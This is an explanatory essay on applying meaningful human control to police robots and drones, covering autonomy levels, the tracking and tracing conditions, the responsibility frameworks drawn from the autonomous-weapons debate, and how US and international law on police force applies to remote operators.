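# Meaningful human control over police robots: from principle to operating rules

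## Police robots and the idea of meaningful human control

A police robot is a ground robot or drone that police use, whether an officer steers it or it works partly on its own. Meaningful human control is a standard for governing such machines. It requires a person's control to be informed and effective enough that the outcome reflects human reasons and someone can be held accountable for it. The standard comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It looks easy to meet in policing because most police robots have an officer at the controls.

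Lawyers have no settled definition of a robot. *Regulating Police Robots*, a legal survey of the field by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, defines one broadly as a machine that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on it. This definition covers both a drone that an officer flies by hand and a patrol machine that drives itself. The Policing Project's *Police Robots*, a template for regulation, also uses "robot" for both ground and air machines.

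### The machines

Bomb-disposal robots are the oldest kind of police robot. They run on wheels or tracks, and an officer steers them remotely using their cameras and other sensors, which is called teleoperation. American police acquired many of their early robots through a military transfer programme that dates from 1990 and 1991, according to CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a 2024 brief from a US centre that evaluates technology for the justice system.

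Four-legged robots, or robot dogs, can climb stairs and cross rough ground that stops many wheeled machines. Models sold to police weigh roughly 38 to 100 pounds. The best known is Boston Dynamics' Spot, which the New York and Los Angeles police have both bought. Police in St. Petersburg, Florida, paid $226,000 for a Spot with an arm, better cameras and a longer-range radio. CJTTEC found that only a handful of American police forces owned a robot dog in 2024, and attributed this to cost.

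Small drones can fly indoors and search rooms before anyone enters, though low ceilings and weak signals cause problems. Larger ones fly from rooftop docks to emergency calls, usually to get there before officers do. Police call this "drone as first responder", or DFR. Chula Vista, California, started it in 2018 from the roof of its police headquarters, with operators controlling the drones from a central room and officers watching the video on their phones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US civil liberties group, notes in *Drones and robots* that covering a whole area this way may take a drone station every few miles.

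Wheeled robots patrol car parks, parks and stations. Isaacs and colleagues mention the Knightscope K5, which New York's police announced they would use to patrol Times Square and its subway station. Humanoid robots are still marginal in policing. In *Humanoids in uniform*, police lieutenant Ravinder Singh writes that police in China have put some in public areas to give information and help read licence plates. He would have American departments start with lobby reports and traffic direction.

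### Four kinds of task

Police use nearly all of these machines for observation. A robot may carry ordinary and thermal cameras, microphones, or laser sensors that measure depth, and the operator views their output on a screen.

Communicating means an officer speaks and listens through the robot. Some models have a touchscreen and camera for two-way conversation with a barricaded person or a hostage. Others have no such link, so an officer can watch someone through them but cannot answer.

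Manipulating objects covers opening doors, carrying a phone or a bag, and picking up a suspicious package. It can come very close to using force. For example, sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a magnet on a drone to take a weapon from an armed suspect (*California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff*, 2026).

Police rarely use robots to apply force. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot carrying explosives, and police outside the United States have fitted robots with pepper spray, tear gas and paintballs. The line between force and other uses is also unclear. Isaacs and colleagues describe a drone attachment, sold as a "sound distraction system", that fires five blasts of 165 decibels each, compared with about 140 decibels for a handgun shot. An operator could plausibly classify its use as communication, but the person in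 the room would not.

### What runs without a person

Police robots are less autonomous than they look. *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a December 2025 study by the European Union's police agency, which lists restricted autonomy, short battery life and a narrow range of tasks among the main limits of the systems now in use.

An American field test from August 2025 gives the same impression. *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* (2026), published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the partners, explains that government researchers first surveyed 22 ground robots on the market. They then gave three to emergency responders from six states: Spot, a second four-legged robot called Vision 60, and the tracked PackBot 525. FireRescue1's *Inside look*, a reprint of the government's account, describes responders using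 handheld controllers to drive the robots through a mock chemical spill and over a rubble pile. In an office building, they combined remote driving with "semi-autonomous functions" to find people playing victims and talk to them. Nobody sent a robot in to complete a task unsupervised. These were rescue exercises with no hostile person in the building, so if anything they make the robots look better than a police operation would.

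One way to describe a robot's autonomy is to place it on a scale, and Isaacs and colleagues set out the usual one. At the bottom is plain teleoperation. Next is assisted teleoperation, in which the robot will not drive into a wall even if the operator steers it there. Under supervisory control, the operator chooses a destination, watches the robot go there and overrides it if necessary. At the top is executive control, where the operator sets a general goal, such as patrolling a site, and the robot works out the rest. Some patrol robots can do this unsupervised. Isaacs and colleagues note, however, that the same robot can sit at different points on the scale for different tasks. For anyone writing rules, it is therefore more useful to assess each function separately than to assess the robot as a whole.

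*Navigation* is the furthest along. Robots keep their balance, avoid obstacles and follow preset routes, and software for flying police drones along such routes was on the market by 2023.

*Detection* means that software picks something out of the sensor data, such as a licence plate, a face, an open window or a person in a closed area. The robot may not act on the result, but the result can still determine what an officer does next.

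*Choice of destination* is separate from navigation. A drone can fly itself to an address that a person has chosen, but it can also follow a patrol plan that sends it past the same doors every night without anyone choosing them that night.

*Speech* may be an officer's live voice, a recording, or an answer that the machine produces itself. The information robots in China presumably produce their own answers to simple questions.

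In the cases with a clear public record, people have controlled the use of *force*. Dallas police set off their explosive charge by remote control. When Ghost Robotics, the maker of Vision 60, exhibited a version with a gun for military buyers, its chief executive stressed that the weapon had no autonomy and that a person had to fire it.

Two phrases from the weapons debate describe a person's role in controlling what a machine does. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot take an action until a person approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both phrases describe control over a particular action, but people often apply them to whole machines.

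When an officer drives a robot dog up a staircase with a joystick, she is in the loop for where it goes. Control software places its feet, adjusts each leg, steers around small obstacles and gets the robot upright if it falls, all without anyone's approval. For these movements she is at most on the loop, meaning that she can stop the robot. On some models she can order the robot to open a door and leave most of the handling to it, but to pick up an object she has to guide the arm. CJTTEC concludes that American police operate these robots with a human in the loop, but this is not true of the walking.

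A policy that promises "a human in the loop" means very little unless it names the function the human controls. Nobody is likely to object to a robot choosing its own footing. But if the police add software that draws a red box around anyone who seems to be holding a gun, the box appears without human approval, and an officer may use force because of it.

### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" emerged because people were dissatisfied with "human control" alone. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence considered an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal tests properly. In March 2013 a defence minister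 assured the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, contrasted these two statements the following month in *Killer Robots* (2013). It objected that a human always sets some of a mission's parameters, so "human control" could describe practically any weapon. It asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

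Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 later reduced the idea to two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force "without any human control whatsoever". The second is that a person who simply presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Article 36 (2015) had already made the second point to British members of parliament in much the same terms.

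Under the premises, two arrangements fall short of meaningful human control, but many cases between them remain undecided. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that they do not settle how far away a person may be, in distance or time. They treat "meaningful" as a sign that the concept still needs a collective definition. Philosophers have since proposed a tracking condition and a tracing condition to fill the gap.

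Critics can fairly reply that a standard based on an undefined word is no standard. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, discussed the difficulties early. "Meaningful" is subjective, and some people think that reliable design gives enough control without a person approving each attack. The analyst Paul Scharre had also pointed out that many existing weapons, which hardly anyone objects to, would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. UNIDIR answered that the laws of war already contain undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", and still function. That is a decent answer for a treaty, whose terms states can argue out over decades, but it does little for a police sergeant who has to decide during an incident.

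In November 2026, the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Their working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch treats the two phrases as names for one requirement and cares more about the substance, as it told the drafters in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026).

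UNIDIR also asked what humans should have control over, a question that applies directly to policing. Article 36's answer was the individual attack. Police robots seldom attack anyone, so the unit of control has to be smaller and more varied. Sending a robot into someone's home, speaking to them through it, taking something out of their hand and using force are each decisions about that person.

### Distance and context

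If a man shuts himself in a house after a neighbour saw him with a knife, an officer at the bedroom door can hear whether he is crying or shouting. She may smell gas, see a child's shoes in the hall, and notice when he starts to move. She is also within reach of the knife, and if he comes at her she may shoot him. If the police send a robot instead, no officer is within reach. If he smashes it, they lose a machine, so they can wait and keep talking. But they can see and hear him only through a camera and a microphone mounted below waist height and connected by radio.

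A suspect may well smash a robot that police send in. In August 2026, police in Portland, Oregon, sent a drone and a robot into a home to locate a man, who damaged both, according to Police1's *Ore. suspect arrested after attacking K-9 with pipe* (2026). Officers then sent in a dog, which subdued him after he struck it with a pipe.

Using a robot to keep officers at a distance does not always leave them with less information, because the robot's view should be compared with what an officer could actually have seen. In October 2022, a kidnapping suspect in St. Petersburg barricaded himself and a child in a car under a highway overpass. Police snipers could not see the car, and a drone had connection problems. The police sent in their robot dog, and its video showed that the man had no firearm and where he and the child were. A detective told CJTTEC that he could not guarantee the rescue would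 have gone as well without the robot. In this case the robot gave officers both more distance and more information, though this is a single success reported by the department that bought it.

### Why remote control does not settle it

Participants in the weapons debate tend to find remote control reassuring. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may leave targeting and force entirely to a human, while the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In 2012 the British government defended its armed Reaper drones on the ground that every use of their weapons depended on commands from the crew. Nearly every police robot would pass if human command were the only test.

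A trigger that only a person can pull addresses the first of Roff and Moyes's premises but not the second. It meets Article 36's requirement of action, but it does not give the officer more information. An officer looking at a dark or frozen picture can pull the same trigger as one who can see a suspect's hands. Accountability also remains unclear, because one officer may steer while another gives the order, and Singh notes that nobody has yet established whether the department, the supervising officer or the manufacturer is responsible for an injury. Roff and Moyes also want a person to be able to intervene in time, which a remote operator can do only while the connection holds.

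Less automation can also weaken control. An officer who had to place each of the robot's four feet manually would fully control its legs but have no attention left for the man in the bedroom. She probably has more control over what happens to him when the robot walks on its own.

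## Conditions that make human control meaningful

An officer may gain control over what happens to a suspect by letting her robot control its own legs. Control in this sense must mean something other than directing the robot's movements. Several later frameworks take their idea of control from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which draws on the philosophical literature on free will.

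### Guidance control, tracking and tracing

In 1998 the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control makes a person morally responsible for an action. Their answer, guidance control, has two parts.

The person must decide through a process that responds to reasons. Someone deciding this way who had a strong reason to act differently would, in a fairly wide range of circumstances, recognise that reason and act on it. An agoraphobic may not meet this condition, because she may see someone in the street who needs help and agree that she ought to go out, but still be unable to.

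The process must also be the person's own. She must believe, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people decide and act, so they apply responsiveness to reasons to the whole system and call this the *tracking condition*. The system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of hardware and software separate the person from the effect. It must also respond to the relevant facts around it, because "do not hurt the child" has no effect if no part of the system can detect a child.

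They took their test for responding to a fact from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose soldiers use some method to find out whether children are near a target. The method tracks the presence of children if it would indicate children whenever they were there and none whenever they were not. A method can give correct answers and still fail this test. For example, an image classifier learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies, apparently without error, by using the snow behind the animal. It would have misclassified a husky standing in snow.

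Ownership becomes the *tracing condition*. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how its use may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases like the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. The main purpose of tracing is to make sure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, though it also helps to find the right person to blame.

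Both conditions are necessary. The reasons a system tracks can belong to someone other than its operator. A self-driving car that keeps to the traffic rules tracks the legislature's reasons, even if its driver would rather speed. People can also do wrong with a system that is under their control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions, and is culpable for that reason.

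### A steered robot with a poor camera

In one example, a man has shut himself in a bedroom, possibly with a knife. Police send in a robot that carries an irritant spray and does only what its operator commands. The room is dim and the camera is poor. The operator's commander has told her to spray the man if he comes towards another person with the knife, and otherwise to keep talking.

Tracking can be tested by changing one fact that bears on the reasons for using force and checking whether the robot's behaviour would change with it. The commander wants force only if the man is threatening someone with a knife, and the law also requires that force be necessary and proportionate. These reasons depend on facts such as what he is holding and whether anyone else is in the room. If he were walking towards his sister with a phone, it would look the same as a knife on the operator's screen, a dark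 smear. If the operator would take the smear for a knife, she would spray him in either case. Tracking then fails, even though a human controls every movement, because the robot's behaviour no longer depends on what he is holding, which is the fact that matters most.

It fails even if he does have the knife, because the operator was right by luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a military version in which a soldier correctly identifies a civilian, but on evidence that would have fitted a fighter equally well. She also compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and waits for a lull, with a novice who fires rashly. The novice wants to hit the target and releases the string himself, but he is not in meaningful control of where the arrow lands.

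Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operator and the interface as parts of the system that must meet the tracking condition. The system can therefore fail that condition even when the robot works properly and only the officer's information is wrong. This seems right for policing, since the man is sprayed with irritant either way.

The robot's camera is inadequate for this decision, though it may be good enough for carrying a phone to the bedroom door. A better camera is one remedy. Another is to let the operator spray only when she can clearly see a knife. If she sees only a smear, she doesn't spray, and a man holding a phone is safe from her mistake. The drawback is a slower response to a real knife. The delay matters little if he is alone and no officer is within reach, but it could be terrible for his sister.

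The tracing condition can be met even when tracking fails. The use of force traces to the operator if she knows how little the camera shows and that she will be held responsible for the spray. If nobody told her about the camera's limits, and the technician who knew of them assumed the commander would allow for them, both conditions may fail.

### A drone that flies itself

Suppose a drone flies from its dock to the address of an emergency call, circles and returns, with nobody steering. A dispatcher chose the address. The drone has a camera but no loudspeaker, and it cannot drop or fire anything.

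The relevant reasons here are mundane. The drone should get there, stay clear of other aircraft, avoid falling on anyone and come back if the dispatcher cancels the call. Regulators, designers and the police chief share these reasons with whoever is on duty. Testers can check whether the drone would give way if a helicopter crossed its route and land somewhere safe if the wind rose above its limit. If it responds properly across a good range of conditions, the flight satisfies tracking. To satisfy tracing, the department needs someone, perhaps the head of the drone unit, who knows where that range ends and accepts that she will answer for what happens.

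The drone that flies itself can therefore be under meaningful human control when the hand-steered robot is not. But even though the drone cannot touch anyone, it can still affect people by filming them. If it records all the way to a call, it films the gardens and windows of people who have nothing to do with the call. A department that wants to avoid filming them has to make the camera respond to that reason, for instance by pointing it at the horizon until the drone arrives. Otherwise the filming is not under meaningful human control, even if the flight is.

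Software that labels people as armed would have the same problem as the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It might base the label on a person's posture or the lighting instead of a gun.

### What the person in charge has to know

Tracking and tracing describe a result but not what a commander needs to find out before she sends a robot through a door. Two frameworks from the weapons debate are more practical here.

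Roff and Moyes list four elements of human control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human action, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard.

They want designers to work "for the practical user and not for an ideal user in a lab". They also say that a person must start the action while the information behind it is still relevant. For example, a clear view of an empty hallway is of little use ten minutes later.

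Roff and Moyes place human control at the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgement, which in war means the individual attack. An order from high command cannot substitute for control at that level. By the same logic, a police chief who approves a policy on sending robots into homes has not exercised control over a particular entry.

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2022) gathered official statements, reports and academic papers from 2013 to 2021 and reduced the requirements in them to five elements, with the earlier ones feeding into the later. His central figure is the deployer, the person who decides to use the weapon, which in a police force is the authorising commander.

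The first condition is *awareness*. The commander must understand the robot, the place where it will work, and how the two will interact, including what an opponent may do to the robot. For example, a commander who knows that the robot can climb stairs and that the house has stairs must also consider that someone at the top could throw a blanket over the camera.

*Weaponeering* is the choice of means, including whether to use the machine at all. Kwik regards the option of not using a weapon as the most powerful control anyone has over it. A commander who cannot tell how a robot will behave in a particular house can decide not to send it in.

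*Context control* covers the limits she sets after choosing the machine. She can switch off functions, restrict where and when it operates, or clear people from the area. She can also keep a live link so that an operator can watch and intervene.

*Prediction* depends on awareness and context control, and *accountability* comes at the end of the chain. When people say that a robot is under control, they usually mean the live link, which is therefore only one part of one element. Kwik also collects three reasons why a person with a stop button may not really be in control. She may not understand the system, trust it too much (automation bias), or not know what is happening around it.

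Kwik's framework covers operations but not design or purchasing. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* takes the wider view that experts should trace human judgement through a weapon's whole life cycle. The wider view is better for police, because a commander cannot choose a different camera for the robot during a siege.

### How much control, and for what

A commander can know all this and still be unsure whether software may propose a suspect, or whether a veto is enough. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) approach these questions by asking what the human is there to do, and they identify three roles.

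As a *fail-safe actor*, the person stops a malfunction from harming civilians. As an *accountability attractor*, the person makes it possible to assign legal responsibility when something goes wrong. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property. The argument for the fail-safe role is that a machine may make fewer mistakes than a soldier and still make some that any soldier would have caught. For example, researchers deliberately fooled image classifiers into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

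In their view, no single arrangement fills all three roles everywhere. One policy is to fix the area, the time and the type of target in advance, but civilians may enter that area. Another is to deny weapons all autonomy, which would ban missile defences that hardly anyone finds troubling. A third is to give a supervisor a veto, but fast machines may leave the supervisor with little to do except watch, and automation bias gets worse when overriding is the person's only power.

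They instead use five levels adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column applies the same levels to a police drone that follows someone with its camera.

| Level | In a weapons system | In a drone that follows a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | The operator finds the person and keeps the camera on him |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses | Software outlines several people and the operator picks one |
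| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve | Software picks one person and waits for the operator's yes |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can abort | The drone starts following someone unless the operator stops it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | The drone follows whoever fits its instructions |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default for every weapon, and states would have to agree on any exception. This is stricter than "human in the loop", which also includes level 3, where a person only says yes or no to the machine's choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini distrust level 3 as a general policy because that person is prone to automation bias. An officer who chooses among five outlined people at least has to look at them.

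In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then "bridge rules" for the exceptions. The "if" part states what the machine is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of human control. For example, if a system only defends against objects and works in a sufficiently structured setting, a supervisor with a veto is enough. Features that make a machine less predictable, such as learning or moving in swarms, require a higher level of control.

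Police could use this form almost unchanged. A drone checking the roofs of a locked industrial estate along a fixed route could reasonably run at level 4. A robot in a bedroom should stay at level 1 or 2 for anything it does to a person there.

### When nobody answers

A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can happen even when nobody intends harm. The programmers know the machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The tracing condition is not met, because no individual both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for its use.

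Amoroso and Tamburrini consider what would happen if such a case reached a criminal court. The commander would argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine did. The engineers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon would each say that they played only a small part and that testing for every battlefield is impossible. The prosecutor might then be unable to prove that anyone had the intent or knowledge that a crime requires.

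In a police example, the manufacturer knows that the robot's radio link fails behind thick concrete. The trainer mentioned this once. The operator assumes the commander knows, and the commander assumes the robot will stop if the link fails.

Critics could say that tracing makes this worse, because it requires only some suitable person somewhere in a long chain, and when responsibility is spread over so many people, none of them ends up responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) addresses this "problem of many hands" with four properties that designers can work towards. It treats all four as necessary but not sufficient, and a system can have each to a greater or lesser degree.

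1. The system has an explicit domain of use, which states where it can work and also where it morally ought to, and it stays inside that domain.
2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, of their roles and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous when the driver thinks the software is in charge and the software treats the driver as in charge.
3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. In short, responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.
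4. Explicit links run between human decisions and what the machine does. Going forward, a person who makes a decision with moral implications knows at the time that she is responsible for it. Going backward, investigators can readily find the decisions that led to any outcome.

The inequality protects the operator from becoming the scapegoat. Suppose a commander orders her to send in a robot with a dead microphone, and she fails to hear a man say he is surrendering. She cannot be held responsible for missing it, because she had no way to hear him. The responsibility moves up to whoever ordered the robot in with a dead microphone.

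The links require more than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because people must log their decisions about design, policy and use. Logging addresses part of the objection because it records who decided what. It does not establish how much blame each person deserves, and several decisions that were each defensible can still combine to cause an injury.

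Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the institution is not enough for war crimes, because it repairs a loss without condemning the crime. Much of what goes wrong with police robots will be less serious, such as a broken door or a search of the wrong flat, and in those cases compensation and discipline can be a larger part of the response.

Human control depends partly on checks made before the robot goes in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system. He has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he should in an emergency. The designers owe him an aircraft that he can check. A police department can give this duty to one named commander for each deployment. Others may still share the blame if something goes wrong, but at least the commander has a reason to ask beforehand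 how concrete walls could affect the robot.

### Is the idea too vague to regulate with?

Critics object that the word "meaningful" is undefined. They also object on practical grounds that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context (*Autonomous weapons*, International Committee of the Red Cross blog, 2018).

Roff and Moyes reply that requiring compliance with the law would not remove the vagueness, because new technology can broaden a legal term such as "attack" until one human decision covers targets scattered over a wide area. Kwik thinks the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the competing lists mostly name the same elements in different words. But he set out to find common ground, and people who agree on the elements can still disagree about how much awareness is enough.

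The theories do not settle how much control is enough in a given context, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge this about their own properties. So the objection succeeds against a policy that uses the phrase "meaningful human control" without elaborating. It is much weaker against the theories, because they lead to questions that a department, or an outsider with access to its records, could check.

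| Question | Source | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Would the operator act differently if the object were harmless? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracking) | Show operators phones and knives through the robot's own camera in poor light, and count the errors |
| Who both knows the robot's limits and expects to answer for its use? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing) | Ask for a name, then question that person |
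| Was the information still current? | Roff and Moyes | Compare the time of the last clear picture with the time of the action |
| Could the commander have kept the robot out? | Kwik | Look for past cases in which a commander did |
| Does the operator choose, or only approve? | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Plant wrong suggestions in training and count how many operators reject |
| Can the operator do everything she answers for? | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Compare her duties with the robot's sensors and controls |
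| Can an outsider get from the outcome to the decisions? | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Give the log of an old incident to someone who was not there |

An operator who mistakes one phone in fifty for a knife may be good enough to report what she sees but not nearly good enough to use force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect thresholds to vary with the purpose in this way, so whoever writes the rules has to set them.

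### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the word "control" because they think it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. As robots do more for themselves, the human's role shifts towards command. The paper follows Australian military doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the elements of command and defines control more narrowly as seeing that orders are carried out. Its model is "mission command", in which the commander sets the limits, the acceptable risk and the purpose, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it.

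The critics are right about micromanagement, such as making an officer place each of a robot's four feet manually. But their criticism applies to policies that deny machines all autonomy, not to tracking and tracing, which allow a person to be in control from far away and long before the robot acts. Kwik's context control also already includes stating the limits in advance.

Mission command depends on trust in a subordinate who understands the purpose, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several of its principles as only partly applicable to machines. Policing adds another difficulty, because a robot told to "go and see if he's all right" can't be disciplined for doing it cruelly, as an officer can. Mission command works better between a commander and the robot's human operator. The commander tells the operator what the robot is there to achieve and what it must not do, and the operator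 uses her judgement within those limits.

### What carries over to police work

The tracking and tracing conditions carry over fully to police robots, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant them for any activity that puts basic rights at stake and apply them to self-driving cars. Kwik's order of decisions also carries over fully. Context control may even be easier for police than for soldiers, because police can often close a street, move the neighbours out and wait.

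Devitt gives the example of a military drone that normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses every source except the camera, it may no longer have enough information to act and may have to withdraw. A police robot that loses its link is in a similar position, and with no officer in the room, stopping will often be safe.

Treating the attack as the unit of human control, as in war, does not suit policing, and neither do the categories of war. An army may target enemy fighters because they are fighters, but police may not attack people for belonging to a class. Devitt notes that in war it has long been considered terrible but not immoral when someone wanders into the path of a shot already fired. A police operator does not have that excuse if she can still stop her robot.

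Military exceptions for speed have little place in policing. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept level 4 for systems that shoot down incoming rockets because a human could not approve each shot in time, but police have hours to decide when a man is alone in a locked bedroom.

It is also unclear who should grant exceptions. For weapons, states are supposed to agree on them, and the nearest equivalents for a police force are a legislature or a city council. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons lets senior officials override its limits. A police department that can waive its own robot policy during an incident has the same weakness, and its commanders will feel the most pressure to use the waiver when they know least about the situation.

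## How the law on police force applies when the officer is not in danger

A police department's rules for its robots must comply with the law on police force. Judges and diplomats developed most of that law for an officer who stands near a suspect and may be hurt or killed if she misjudges him. An officer who steers a robot from a van two streets away is not in that danger, and lawyers disagree about how much this changes.

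### The American tests

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable seizures, and the Supreme Court counts force used to stop or arrest someone as part of a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot an unarmed teenager who was climbing a fence to get away after a burglary. The Court ruled that police may use deadly force to prevent a suspect's escape only if he poses a threat of serious physical harm, "either to the officer or to others".

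*Graham v. Connor* (1989) applies to every kind of force police use. A court considers how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or other people, and whether he was resisting or fleeing. It must judge the force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene", without hindsight, and allow for officers often having to make "split-second judgments" in tense, fast-changing situations.

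An officer can therefore act lawfully even when she is wrong, provided her mistake is reasonable. In *Policing Police Robots*, law professor Elizabeth Joh (2016) writes that courts have in practice deferred heavily to officers who said they feared for their lives, even when the fear was mistaken.

When officers operate a robot from a distance and the suspect cannot harm any of them, deadly force under *Garner* has to be justified by a threat to others. The immediate threat considered under *Graham* must likewise be to others. The allowance for split-second judgments also shrinks when the operator can back the robot out of the room and take time to think.

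### Who is the officer on the scene?

Under *Graham*, courts must imagine a reasonable officer on the scene, but when police send in a robot, the suspect may be the only person there.

A court could imagine an officer standing in the robot's place. If the suspect pointed a gun at that officer, she could reasonably shoot him. But this reasoning would excuse the operator based on a fear the operator had no reason to feel.

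It makes more sense to imagine a reasonable operator who has the same view on screen as the real one and is equally safe. The law of negligence already works this way. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) quotes the American Law Institute's 1934 summary of that law, which compares a person's conduct with that of "a reasonable man under like circumstances". For an operator, those circumstances include being out of range.

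They also include her poor view of the room. Jay Stanley (2016), in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), warns that remote officers are more likely to misread a situation because they lack the all-round awareness of someone present. If a court simply accepts the operator's view as one of her circumstances, a department that buys a bad camera will be excused for more mistakes. The court can avoid this by asking what a reasonable operator would do about a dark smear on her screen when nobody is in danger, which is usually to look again.

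The operator's decision may not be the one to judge. If the authorising commander gave the order, the commander's decision should arguably be compared with that of a reasonable commander, who may have had hours to decide. Isaacs and colleagues note that several people watching from a distance can share in a decision to use force. Each may feel less responsible, or the group may be calmer than one frightened officer would have been.

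After Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman in 2016, Joh asked a reporter, "What does 'objectively reasonable' lethal robotic force look like?" (Stanford CIS, *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*). Courts have had few chances to answer because American police so rarely use robots to apply force.

### Necessity, proportionality and precaution

The main international standard is the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials*, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. It is not a treaty, but lawyers widely accept it as an authoritative statement of the law. Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, explained its requirements in an April 2014 report to the Human Rights Council.

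Heyns's account of *necessity* has three parts. Police must be unable to achieve a legitimate aim without force. They may use no more force than the aim requires. The person must also present an immediate threat, where "immediate" means "a matter of seconds, not hours".

A robot can make each part of the legal test for using force harder to satisfy. If police can keep talking to the suspect through the robot's loudspeaker, they may not need force at all. If the robot can block a doorway, they may need less force. If the suspect cannot reach anyone, he is unlikely to hurt someone within seconds.

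Heyns explains that *proportionality* limits how much force police may use, even if only greater force would work. Under Principle 9, police may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns counts bombs as intentional lethal force, so police who use a robot to deliver them must meet this standard. Protecting the robot from damage could never justify such force, because the robot is property.

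*Precaution* concerns what police do before anyone has to decide whether to shoot. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers had killed suspected terrorists who they honestly but mistakenly believed were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the soldiers' decision to fire did not violate the right to life, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. A court could similarly excuse a robot operator's mistake but still rule against the police force that gave her a camera too poor for deciding whether to shoot.

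Precaution can also count in favour of robots. Under Principle 2, governments should give officers shields, helmets and similar equipment to reduce their need for weapons. A robot that lets officers stay behind cover serves the same purpose, so a police force that has one available but sends officers to break down a door may have to explain why it did not use the robot.

Principle 10 requires police to give a clear warning before using firearms, with enough time for the person to respond. Police may skip the warning if giving it would put officers at undue risk, but an operator in a van can seldom claim that exception. She would have to show that the delay would have endangered someone else or that a warning would have been pointless. A robot that carries a weapon but no loudspeaker is therefore hard to use lawfully.

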